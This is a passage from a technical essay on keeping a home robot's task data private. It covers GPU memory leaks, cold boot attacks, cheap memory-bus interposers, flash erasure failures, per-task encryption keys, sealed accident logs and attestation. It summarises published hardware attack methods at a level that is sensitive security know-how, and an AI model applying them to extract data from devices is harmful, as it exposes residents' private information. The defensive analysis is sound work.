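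SC Media reports that one large AMD card leaked about 5.5 MB per kernel (a single program run on the card), or about 181 MB for each question to the language model. A raw camera frame of a bedroom is half the size of the 5.5 MB leak. The stolen text had minor errors. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* mentions a case in which the eavesdropper got "Facebook" where the model had produced a different name.

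AMD has been fixing such leaks ever since. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* announced a mode that stops programs from running side by side on the processor and clears its registers between them. According to AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers a related flaw, this mode is off by default and slows down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD began releasing these fixes in May 2024. A year later, *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* (Shanmugam, 2025) added code to Linux that clears local memory and registers on an older family of AMD chips. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a similar leak from the processor's much larger global memory, and Linux drivers have prevented that leak since kernel version 6.10. AMD's May 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) still listed a flaw in how graphics firmware cleans up shared registers.

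NVIDIA was not among the affected makers, so the bedroom robot's graphics processor appears to be free of this flaw. The flaw still matters for robot design. TZ-LLM, for example, hands its accelerator back to Linux after every protected job, and a robot that copied this would have to make sure that no scratch data went back with it. Programmers can clear local memory themselves, but TechRepublic reports that they would have to change every kernel that uses it and then check that the compiler had not removed the new instructions as useless.

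### What is left of twenty minutes of video

The raw video of the tidy-up, about 99.5 GB, would only just fit in the Jetson's 128 GB of memory. If the robot went straight to the next room, the new video would fill the remaining space in under six minutes, even if no other software needed that space.

In practice, the robot has to discard or compress raw frames as it works. Compressing them may not protect privacy the way discarding them does. At 4 megabits a second, a plausible rate for video of this size, a recording of the whole tidy-up takes up 600 MB, less than half a percent of the memory. A robot that never writes to a drive could still hold dozens of such recordings in memory.

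The data most likely to last is smaller still. The table gives rough sizes, with assumptions chosen for illustration.

| What the robot keeps | Assumption | Size after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Every frame | 99.5 GB |
| Compressed video | 4 megabits a second | 600 MB |
| Image features | 1,024 two-byte numbers per frame | 74 MB |
| Joint commands | Seven joints, two bytes each, 1,000 times a second | 17 MB |
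| Map of the room | 5 by 5 by 2.5 metres, one byte per 2 cm cube | 8 MB |
| Event log | Ten 100-byte lines a second | 1.2 MB |

The data in the last four rows adds up to about 100 MB, a thousandth of the raw video. It is also the most useful data to keep, since a map saves the robot from exploring the bedroom again, and features let it recognise a person or object it has seen before. A company could truthfully say "we never store video" even if its robot stores the data in all four rows.

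### Memory after the power goes off

A computer's main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit in a tiny capacitor that is either charged or not. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every cell at intervals of milliseconds. That interval is set very conservatively, and most cells would keep their value far longer without a refresh. When data survives after it was supposed to be gone, this is called remanence.

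In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured how long memory keeps its contents without power, using six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled the memory with a known pattern, cut the power, and later counted the wrong bits. Fully decayed memory has about 50% wrong bits, because half of them match by chance. At normal operating temperatures, between 25 and 44 °C, the memory that decayed fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. They then cooled the chips to about −50 °C with a can of compressed-air duster.

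| Computer | Time without power | Wrong bits, operating temperature | Wrong bits, −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 desktop | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| 2001 laptop | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| 2006 laptop | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

One memory module kept in liquid nitrogen had errors in only 0.17% of its bits after an hour outside the computer. The researchers used this slow decay to recover the keys of several popular disk-encryption systems, in what is now called a cold boot attack. Computers store extra values derived from the key alongside it, so the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key of the standard AES cipher within seconds, even when a tenth of the stored bits had decayed.

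Newer memory usually loses data faster than older memory at room temperature. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested seven DDR3 and DDR4 modules in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017). At room temperature, the modules lost a significant part of their data within three seconds. At −25 °C, they kept 90 to 99% of it during the roughly five seconds it took to move them to another machine.

3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) reports tests of 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 °C, without deliberate cooling. Most of them held little useful data after three seconds without power. The exception was a 4 GB DDR4 module, in which 6% of bits were wrong after 20 seconds and 48% after 80, although an 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once. The exact times are uncertain because 3mdeb ran each series only once and could not control the temperature.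 Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes before leaving a switched-off computer unattended, and finds no practical difference between a normal shutdown and pulling the plug.

Pictures survive this decay better than most data. 3mdeb simulated the errors on a sentence and on a picture of a teapot. The sentence was becoming unintelligible with 10% of the bits wrong, but the teapot was still clearly recognisable with 30% wrong, and some of its edges were visible at 40%. A raw frame of the bedroom would degrade like the teapot. Compressed video is more fragile, because one error can make much of what follows unreadable.

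For the bedroom robot, whether the power goes off at all may matter more. A home robot probably spends the night on its charging dock, switched on or asleep, and 3mdeb points out that a sleeping computer keeps refreshing its memory. Data in volatile memory can therefore remain for weeks after the task ends unless the robot overwrites it or shuts down completely.

### Memory encryption

Encryption protects data left in the memory chips. The processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that never leaves the processor. Anyone who removes or chills the chips gets only encrypted data.

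Some older memory protection only looked like encryption. Scramblers in Intel's processors mix data with pseudo-random numbers, originally to reduce electrical noise. Yitbarek and colleagues worked out these numbers from the memory contents and recovered a disk-encryption key from DDR4. They also calculated that a strong cipher could replace the scrambler without slowing memory reads, provided it did not have to detect tampering.

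Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP all encrypt protected memory, and Arm's design for CCA also calls for encryption. TrustZone does not encrypt memory by itself, so data in the memory chips may be unencrypted unless the processor's maker adds encryption, as NVIDIA did on the Jetson Thor.

The strength of the encryption also varies. Early SGX, on personal computers, could detect altered memory and old data put back in place of new, but it covered at most 512 MB. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up those checks and chose a deterministic cipher. The encrypted block C depends only on the key K, the address a and the data P:

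C = E(K, a, P)

Writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted block. Someone watching the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats and match blocks to values they already know, even though they cannot read the data directly.

Camera frames would reveal little to such an observer, because sensor noise changes the pixels slightly from one frame to the next. The map would reveal more, because most of it stays the same until something in the room moves, so the blocks that change could show where a person got out of bed. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the processor also sends memory addresses unencrypted, which lets an observer follow which parts of its data a protected program is using.

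### The 2025 attacks on encrypted servers

Watching memory traffic once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. In 2025, three attacks brought the cost down to what a hobbyist could afford. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

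Battering RAM is the cheapest of these attacks. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says its interposer cost less than 50 euros. The interposer interferes with the signals so that a request for one memory location reaches another. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts its cost at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted a key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. It also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

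| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | The server's motherboard | Ability to read and write memory protected by SGX; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory and its kernel | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

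The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments were fully up to date. With the stolen keys, an attacker could make an unprotected computer appear to be a protected one.

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix. Intel (2025) wrote that Battering RAM and WireTap fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of flaws. It recommended an integrity-checking mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD announced no mitigation for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

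The KU Leuven team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reports, and the chipmakers responded with firmware defences. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, describes how Battering RAM defeated those defences.

### A robot that the attacker can hold

It is reasonable for chipmakers to exclude physical attacks when the hardware sits in a locked data centre, but much less so for a home robot, which both a thief and the owner can physically attack. Research on protecting models on users' devices often excludes these attacks too. For instance, Abdollahi and colleagues left them out of their trial of Arm CCA.

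The T5000's memory chips are soldered down, which gives the robot some protection because the three interposers fit between a removable memory module and its socket. An attacker would have to work on the solder joints and deal with a different type of memory and processor. Yitbarek and colleagues judge that soldering makes attacks more cumbersome but does not fully deter them. The results from servers therefore show that encrypted memory can fail against a cheap device, but not that anyone can do the same to a Jetson for $1,000. TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, which may be easier to get on a robot because the owner may be able to replace Linux.

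Soldering helps less against a cold boot attack, because the attacker can leave the chips in place and restart the machine with different software. Won and Bhasin, in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, did this on an early Raspberry Pi whose memory is stacked on top of the processor. With less than $10 of equipment and the chip at −30 °C, they recovered a test picture with 99.7% accuracy, along with a disk-encryption key. At −10 °C and above, they recovered little.

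That Raspberry Pi had neither secure boot nor encrypted memory. Secure boot should stop a thief from starting the bedroom robot with other software, although published flaws in the Jetson series' start-up process show that it can fail. Clearing the memory at every start is a good second defence. 3mdeb notes that this works only if the memory stays in the same machine, which is likely when it is soldered in. Encrypting the memory is a third defence if the processor picks a new key at every start. If the key stayed the same, the memory controller would decrypt the old frames for whatever software was running.

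Some designers keep their most sensitive data in memory on the processor chip instead of in DRAM. Cooling does not preserve this kind of memory long enough to help an attacker. But *Volt Boot*, the attack in *SRAM Has No Chill*, kept the memory powered from outside while the rest of the chip restarted, and recovered the contents of three Arm chips with 100% accuracy. On-chip memory is also small, so it suits keys better than video. The largest cache on those chips held 1 MB, less than half of one frame of bedroom video.

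A thief who takes the robot after the task can recover at most the data the wipe missed. To watch the memory during a task, someone has to open the robot beforehand, fit a device and return the robot to work, which an owner or a repair technician could do more easily than a thief. An owner who wants to spy on a guest could much more easily hide a camera in the bedroom. Reading the robot's memory would give that owner more than a camera mainly if it still held data from before they decided to spy.

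## Erasing the data after the task, and what has to be kept

How much a thief or a prying owner can find in the robot after a task depends on the wipe. A secure wipe is erasure meant to make data unrecoverable by a stated class of attacker. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) likewise define sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". They wrote the guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the current revision in September 2025. The July draft describes three levels:

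- Clear replaces the data everywhere that ordinary read and write commands can reach. It stops someone who has only those commands.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and leaves the device potentially reusable.
- Destroy gives the same protection, but the device can never store data again.

Malicious software on the bedroom robot can usually use only the drive's ordinary commands, so clearing would be enough to stop it from recovering the data. Purging is needed against a thief who can remove the chips. Destruction makes sense only when the robot is being scrapped.

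### Deleting, overwriting and destroying the key

Deleting a file normally removes only the entry that records where the file is. Overwriting replaces the file's data with other data. Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted data where it is and destroys the key.

Deletion is least reliable on flash storage, because the storage device controls when data is erased. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner et al., 2025) describes the commands for eMMC, a type of flash chip with a built-in controller that is common in mobile devices.

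| Command | What the chip must do |
|---|---|
| Erase | Make the range read as blank; it may do the physical erasing later |
| Trim | The same, for smaller units |
| Discard | Accept that the range is no longer needed; it may still return some or all of the old data |
| Sanitize | Remove all data from the area that the computer can no longer address |

A robot could therefore report the bedroom video as deleted even though the command it used allows the chip to keep returning it. *SSD Forensic* (2023) tested deletion on a SanDisk solid-state drive. Most deleted files could be recovered intact, and in two of the four sets of test files, none had disappeared after 12 hours. The test recovered nothing after the drive was formatted.

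Overwriting can fail even in ordinary memory, because the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can remove writes that nothing reads. Suppose the vision program fills a frame's buffer with zeros and then releases the buffer. Nothing will read those zeros, so the compiler leaves out the instruction that writes them. The program still gives correct results, but the frame stays in memory.

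Programmers have known about this problem for years and still get it wrong. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues examined 11 open-source security projects that had written their own wiping functions in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (2017). Four used methods that could fail, and another four had a sound function but did not use it consistently. The researchers also modified a compiler to keep wiping instructions, with almost no loss of speed.

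The C language now has a function for erasing memory, *memset_explicit(3)*, which compilers are not allowed to remove. It can still miss copies that the compiler made elsewhere. Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data* recommends such functions in most situations, but adds that the only more thorough method at present is to write the whole sensitive operation in assembly language. That is feasible for a routine that handles a key, but hardly for a vision system. For the frames, the secure operating system should wipe the vision program's whole memory region after the program has stopped, which erases the copies there without having to locate them.

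A further problem is that overwriting a file on flash leaves the old data in place. The controller can write one page at a time but can erase only a whole block, which holds hundreds of pages. When the computer overwrites a file, the controller writes the new data to a free page and marks the old page invalid. The zeros meant to replace the bedroom video therefore go to other pages, and the video stays on the chip until the controller erases the block that holds it.

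Cryptographic erasure avoids this but makes security depend on the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it if the device may have stored sensitive data before encryption was turned on. They also warn that a backup copy of the key could later unlock the data, and that software encryption often keeps its keys in the file system, where stale copies are again a problem. Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*, add that a weak random number generator could let an attacker recover the key.

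### What tests on solid-state drives found

In the classic 2011 study *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase the data, and then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

| Method | Result |
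|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Of 12 drives, 8 claimed to support it and 4 carried it out reliably |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of its data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | Every published method failed in at least some runs, leaving up to 76% of the file |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79 to 87% of the deleted data remained on the solid-state drive tested |
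| Strong magnetic field | All data intact |

One of the faulty drives reported a successful erasure, but all its data remained and the computer could still open the file system. Two others erased properly only if they had just been reset, and otherwise reported that the erasure had failed. The eighth drive encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether it had destroyed the key. In a separate test with 1,000 small files, one drive held up to 16 old copies of some files.

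Wei and colleagues proposed scrubbing, in which the controller overwrites the old page in place by setting every cell to the same state. Buddhanoy and colleagues tested this on modern chips, which stack their cells in layers. Scrubbing removed practically all the data on the target page but damaged data on neighbouring pages. On chips that store three bits per cell, the median error rate in the neighbours rose to about 5% or 13%, depending on the cell design. Both rates are too high for standard error correction, which cannot handle even 0.93%.

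The paper's own method programs the cells more gently. It kept the median error rate below 0.8% on fresh three-bit chips but removed only a little over 90% of the old data. A robot maker could use it only if the chip's controller supported it.

Data left on a flash chip can also remain readable after the product is scrapped. Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, recovered earlier data from 76 of 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new, and they attribute this to recycled chips. They found no sign of recycling in 435 expensive drives. A flash chip from a scrapped robot could likewise be reused in a USB drive with the robot's data still on it.

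Given these results, the bedroom robot can't rely on writing video to the drive unencrypted and erasing the file later. Purging the whole drive is more reliable if the manufacturer has implemented the command correctly, but it would also delete the robot's software and the owner's maps. Encrypting task data before it reaches the drive is the only practical way to erase one task's data and keep everything else.

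### How long the robot's wipe takes

Memory has no controller that moves data around, so the robot can overwrite it in place. The shortest possible time is the amount of data divided by the memory bandwidth:

t = 128 GB ÷ 273 GB/s ≈ 0.47 seconds

The table gives the same calculation for parts of the memory. The last row is based on an assumed write speed of 2 GB a second for the developer kit's 1 TB drive.

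| What the robot overwrites | Size | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| All memory | 128 GB | 0.47 s |
| Raw video of the whole task | 99.5 GB | 0.36 s |
| Compressed video | 600 MB | 2.2 ms |
| Features, joint commands, map and log | 100 MB | 0.4 ms |
| The whole drive | 1 TB | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

A real wipe would take longer. Other programs share the memory connection, and the wipe program cannot overwrite the memory it is running from. It also has to flush its zeros from the processor's caches to the memory chips, which may still hold the old frame until then. At full speed, the wipe would occupy the connection for about 470 motor-control cycles, so the arm should come to rest first. At a tenth of the bandwidth, the wipe would take 4.7 seconds, which is still acceptable while the robot returns to the dock.

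A key is only 32 bytes, and Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second. But destroying a key protects only the data encrypted with it. The policy needs readable frames, so the frames in its working memory are not encrypted with the task's key. The Jetson's memory encryption does not hide them from software that can read that memory. The robot therefore has to overwrite its working memory and destroy the key to any data it wrote to the drive.

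### One key for each task

Storage makers are developing something similar for data centres. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) describes Key Per I/O, a feature that lets each write to a drive use a different encryption key. A separate machine stores the keys, and the drive loses its copies when it loses power. The operator can erase one person's data from every drive at once by deleting that person's key. Suhler leaves open how to prove that all copies of the key are gone, a difficulty that applies to every kind of wipe.

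On the bedroom robot, the secure world could manage a small set of keys:

| Key | What it encrypts | Where it is | When the robot destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task key | Anything from this task that goes to the drive | Secure memory only | At the end of the task |
| Map key | The floor plan | On the drive, encrypted under a key the owner controls | When the owner deletes the map |
| Record key | One safety or accident record | Outside the robot, once the record is complete | When the legal period ends |

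The task key must be random. A designer might be tempted to calculate it from the secret in the chip's fuses and a task number, which would save storing it:

K = F(device secret, task number)

But the fuses are permanent, so deleting K achieves nothing if someone can make the chip repeat the calculation and get K back.

The robot should also never write the key to the drive, even in encrypted form. If it saves a copy encrypted under the fuse key so that it can resume after a power cut, the drive may keep old copies of that file after the robot deletes it. A thief who can get the robot to decrypt one of them can read the task's data. If the robot keeps the key only in secure memory, it can't resume after a power cut, so a robot tidying a room would have to start the room again.

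### When the wipe is interrupted, delayed or blocked

If power fails 0.2 seconds into a full-speed wipe, the wipe has overwritten about 55 GB and left 73 GB. The remaining data usually fades within seconds at room temperature but lasts longer in the cold. The robot should therefore destroy the key first, because that is the quickest step, and clear the rest of its memory at the next start, before any other software runs. Suhler describes a useful rule for drives, which is that a drive in the middle of a purge accepts no reads or writes until the purge succeeds.

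Some tasks have no clear end. The robot may get stuck under the bed, or the owner may say "keep an eye on the baby" and leave it running for a week. A time limit solves the first problem. The secure world could destroy the key after 30 minutes, even if the task is unfinished, unless someone presses a button on the robot to extend the limit. Continuous tasks need erasure by age. If the robot makes a new key every minute and destroys each one five minutes after its minute is over, the drive never holds more than six minutes of readable recordings. The secure world would have to overwrite old frames in memory on the same schedule.

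A compromised Linux could withhold the message that the task is over, so the wipe must happen by default, on a timer that Linux cannot stop or set back. RT-TEE has such a timer, but ordinary OP-TEE runs only when Linux schedules it. On a robot with OP-TEE alone, the separate microcontroller that guards the motors could restart the main computer if the secure world did not confirm the wipe in time. Clearing the memory at start-up would then erase the data. None of this helps if the attacker has broken into the secure world or copied the frames out before the task ended.

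An attacker may also want the wipe to happen early. A false "task over" message sent right after the arm has hit somebody would destroy the evidence, so any accident record needs a key that this message does not affect.

### A policy that has learned from the home

If the robot improves its policy by practising in the bedroom, the recordings change the policy's weights. In the simplest kind of training, each example x shifts the weights w a little in the direction that reduces the error L:

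w′ = w − η∇L(w, x)

Here η sets the size of the step and ∇L its direction. Erasing x does not change w′. Attackers usually can't read a picture directly from the weights, but they can sometimes work out whether a particular example was in the training data, as in the attacks that Abdollahi and colleagues measured on Arm CCA. The change in the weights is also task data, so a robot that keeps it has not fully erased the task data.

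The robot could store the factory weights unchanged and put everything it learns at home in a separate file, encrypted with a key used only for that file. Destroying that key returns the policy exactly to its factory state, which works well when the owner sells the robot.

Removing one task out of many is much harder. Suppose the robot has learned from 30 tidy-ups and a guest asks it to forget the fifth. Subtracting the fifth change is not enough, because the robot calculated every later change from weights the fifth had already altered. It would have to restore a copy saved before the fifth task and retrain on tasks 6 to 30, but it has already erased those recordings. A maker who promises erasure after every task can discard what the policy learns when each task ends, or not let it learn from private rooms at all. A maker who keeps the learning would have to tell the residents that some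 trace of each task remains.

### Records that somebody wants to keep

The owner probably wants the robot to remember the floor plan, and perhaps where the socks are kept. Some robot memory systems are designed to keep far more. *ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company XDream Robotics that stores an unchangeable record of each event, such as a conversation or something the robot perceived. The system derives its working knowledge from those records and keeps the earlier version when that knowledge changes.

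This design lets the robot correct its mistakes. If it wrongly concludes that a medicine belongs to the guest, it can go back to the original event, which it could not do if it had erased its recordings and kept only its conclusions. The compromise with the least risk is to keep conclusions that are easy for the owner to check and reveal little about people, such as the position of the furniture, and erase the rest. The erasure premise then has to read "everything except a published list".

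The law may add to that list. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines to log interventions and the versions of their safety software, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behavior must also record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. Both records are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms. The regulation excludes many household electrical appliances, so it covers hospital robots more clearly than household ones.

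The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if product law also requires an outside assessment. A system that decides whether a person is too close to the robot's arm is more likely to qualify than a policy that picks up socks. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

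By contrast, the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping data about identifiable people for longer than its purpose requires. People can also demand that their data be erased, but this right does not apply where a law requires the data to be kept or somebody needs it for a legal claim. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which may cover the owner's use at home, but it applies to a hospital and to a manufacturer that receives the data.

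The duties to erase data and to keep logs conflict less than they seem to. A log entry such as "Person at 0.4 metres, arm stopped in 80 milliseconds" describes a safety decision without showing who was in the bed, and the logging rules don't require keeping the whole bedroom video. A maker who cites those rules as a reason to keep the video is probably overstating them.

### The case for an event recorder, and the case against

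If the robot's arm knocks an elderly patient to the floor and the robot then wipes all its data on schedule, nobody can establish whether a sensor failed, the control policy selected a bad action or the patient grabbed the arm. The manufacturer wrote the wipe program and may well be the defendant, in which case it would benefit from the loss of evidence. New cars in the EU already carry a recorder for the moments around a crash, and a robot that moves among frail people seems to need one at least as much.

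The privacy objection is that the robot would still be recording in a bedroom. Once a record exists, the police, an insurer or a former partner's lawyer can ask for it, and a company can later find new uses for it. The owner might even bump the arm on purpose to make the robot save footage of a guest. If the robot erases the data, none of them can use it.

The recorder could keep the last 30 seconds of data in secure memory, continually overwriting the oldest part, and save them only after a hard contact or an emergency stop. For seven joints, 30 seconds of commands, measured angles and motor currents at 1,000 cycles a second come to about 1.3 MB. Compressed video of the same period would add 15 MB and be far more intrusive. The joint data would show how hard the arm pushed and whether it followed its commands, which may settle many disputes. An investigator may need the video to work out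 why the policy chose to move there, because the joint data would not show this.

### Sealing and encrypting the record

A trustworthy record must be hard to alter and hard to read without permission, which require separate mechanisms. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, propose the first for robots, adapting a system called SealFS:

1. Before the robot starts work, a hardware security module generates a long random key. Investigators keep a copy somewhere safe.
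2. For each log entry, the module takes the next piece of the key and overwrites that piece in its own memory.
3. It uses the piece to compute a code from the entry's contents and position in the log, and stores the code.
4. An investigator later recomputes all the codes from the safe copy.

An intruder who takes over the robot cannot forge earlier log entries, because the module no longer has the key pieces that sealed them. Deleting or shortening the log also makes the check fail. If each entry uses 32 bytes of key and the robot writes ten entries a second, a 20-minute tidy-up uses 384 kB of key. The seal does not guarantee that entries written after the intruder takes control are genuine. Abela and colleagues were still building the robot version when they published.

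Removing an old entry from a sealed log looks like tampering. To allow erasure, the robot can encrypt each record with its own key, then seal the encrypted version. When the legal retention period ends, somebody destroys that key, and the contents become unreadable. The seal remains valid because the encrypted bytes have not changed. The log still shows that an incident took place, and when.

The remaining choice is who can open the record. The robot can split the key K into two halves, using a random number A:

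B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K, but together they restore it. If the resident holds A and an independent accident investigator holds B, neither can open the record without the other, and either can make it permanently unreadable by destroying their half. This protects the resident from a curious investigator, but it also lets a resident who caused the accident destroy the evidence. A court could require a third party to hold a spare copy of A, but someone would eventually have to erase that copy too.

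## Attestation as evidence of what the robot ran

The wipe, the key handling and the sealed records work only if the robot runs the software its maker described, and nobody can tell that by looking at it. An outside verifier usually checks this through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded.

### The exchange, and who holds each key

Suppose a resident's phone is the verifier for the bedroom robot. The exchange has four steps:

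1. As the robot starts, each stage of the software computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The robot's root of trust adds each hash to a running record.
2. The phone sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
3. The root of trust signs the record together with the challenge.
4. The phone checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the record with a list of known-good values.

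The challenge stops malicious software from replaying an old report. The record works by chaining:

new record = H(old record, hash of the next stage)

H is the hash function. Software can extend the record but cannot reset it without a restart, so malicious software that loads late cannot erase the evidence that it loaded.

| Key | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private attestation key | The root of trust inside the robot | Sign reports |
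| Public attestation key | Anyone | Check reports |
| Certification key | The maker of the security hardware | Vouch that an attestation key belongs to genuine hardware |
| Code-signing key | The robot's manufacturer | Approve software for the robot to run |

The phone also has to check that the public key belongs to this robot. Otherwise, malicious software could forward the challenge to a clean robot elsewhere and return its answer. Printing the public key on the robot's body would prevent this.

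Some attestation systems use a single secret key, shared by the device and the verifier, because this method needs less computation. Anyone who can check a report with that key can also forge one. If the manufacturer held the key, a resident could not use a report as evidence against the manufacturer, so the resident needs a system with separate private and public keys.

*Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that nobody can forge an attestation report if the underlying signatures are secure. The proof assumes that the private key stays private, but the TEE.fail attack on servers showed that this is not guaranteed when an attacker can open the machine. Zain and colleagues also point out that the official TPM specification defines attestation in program code, without formal security guarantees.

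### Four different claims

A manufacturer could use the word "attested" for any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The robot loaded this code.
2. The code is still unmodified.
3. The code ran from start to finish.
4. The code produced this output.

Attestation at boot is evidence only of what the robot loaded. Researchers have built systems that support the stronger claims, mostly on computers much smaller than the robot's Jetson.

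To show that code stays unmodified, a device has to measure it repeatedly. In the system that Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe, the device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results until a verifier collects them. Each measurement is

M = (t, H(memory), MAC(K, t, H(memory)))

where t is the time and MAC is a code that requires the secret key K. Only the protected measuring program can use K. Malicious software can delete stored measurements but not forge them, and the verifier will notice the gap. The clock must also be out of software's reach. Otherwise, an intruder could delete an incriminating measurement, turn the clock back, and leave while the device takes a clean one for the same moment.

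An intruder who leaves before the next measurement goes undetected. If the robot measured itself once a minute and an intruder stayed for one second at a random moment, the chance of detection would be one in 60. An intruder who knew the schedule could avoid detection altogether, so Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals derived from the secret key. Even with irregular intervals, an intruder could copy a photograph within one second.

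Measuring more often takes more processor time. On a 1 GHz board, measuring 10 MB took 286 milliseconds. At that speed, measuring the π0 policy's 5.7 GB would take nearly three minutes, though the Jetson should be much faster. The robot could abandon a measurement when the motor loop needs the processor, but malicious software could then create the same demand to avoid being measured.

Code can also be intact without ever having run. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes how malicious software could run its own program and then restore the expected one before the check. The paper's system, which later papers call APEX, adds hardware that controls a bit named EXEC, which no software can write to. The hardware sets the bit to 1 when the approved program starts at its first instruction. It resets the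 bit to 0 if anything interrupts the program, or alters the code, the finished output or the challenge before the report is complete.

The report covers the code, the output and EXEC. If EXEC is 1, the verifier knows that the program ran to the end after the challenge arrived and that the output came from that run. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrated this with a fire sensor, whose reports let a fire department confirm that the approved program had read the temperature from the right input.

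The ban on interruptions suits a sensor reading, but the bedroom robot's policy runs for 20 minutes on a computer that must also serve a motor loop every millisecond. APEX would suit short jobs that the robot can do with its arm at rest, such as the wipe. APEX also does not check the approved program for bugs, so an attacker may be able to hijack the program with carefully chosen input and still get a valid proof.

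*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks in which malicious input makes unmodified code run in the wrong order, for example by overwriting the address that a function returns to. TRACES records the route a program takes through its own code, omitting only the jumps that the verifier can work out from the code. The secure world sends this log to the verifier when the program ends, the log is full or a timer runs out. It then keeps control of the processor until the verifier replies, so malicious software cannot suppress the evidence. The verifier can let the program continue or order a repair, such as wiping the memory or replacing the program.

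On the bedroom robot, the wait could leave the arm in mid-swing until a reply arrives over Wi-Fi. Caulfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem for real-time systems and suggest letting the program keep running until the next report is due, although this also gives an attacker more time.

The log is also private task data, because a vision program takes a different path through its code depending on whether it finds a person in the bed. Sending the log to a verifier outside the home would therefore break containment. The log could also be large. The benchmark with the longest log produced 12.9 kB in 13.4 milliseconds. At that rate, the tidy-up would produce about 1.2 GB, twice the size of the compressed video.

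### Proving a neural network's answer without showing the image

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs of execution to neural networks on small devices. Without seeing the sensor reading, the verifier can check that it came directly from the sensor and that a particular model processed it. The design also hides the private part of the model from the device's owner.

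The neural-network software stays out of the secure world, where a bug in it could expose everything else. It runs in normal-world memory that the secure world protects temporarily:

1. The secure world locks the memory, checks the code and model against a stored hash, and decrypts the private weights.
2. It blocks interrupts and starts the program, which reads the sensor and runs the network.
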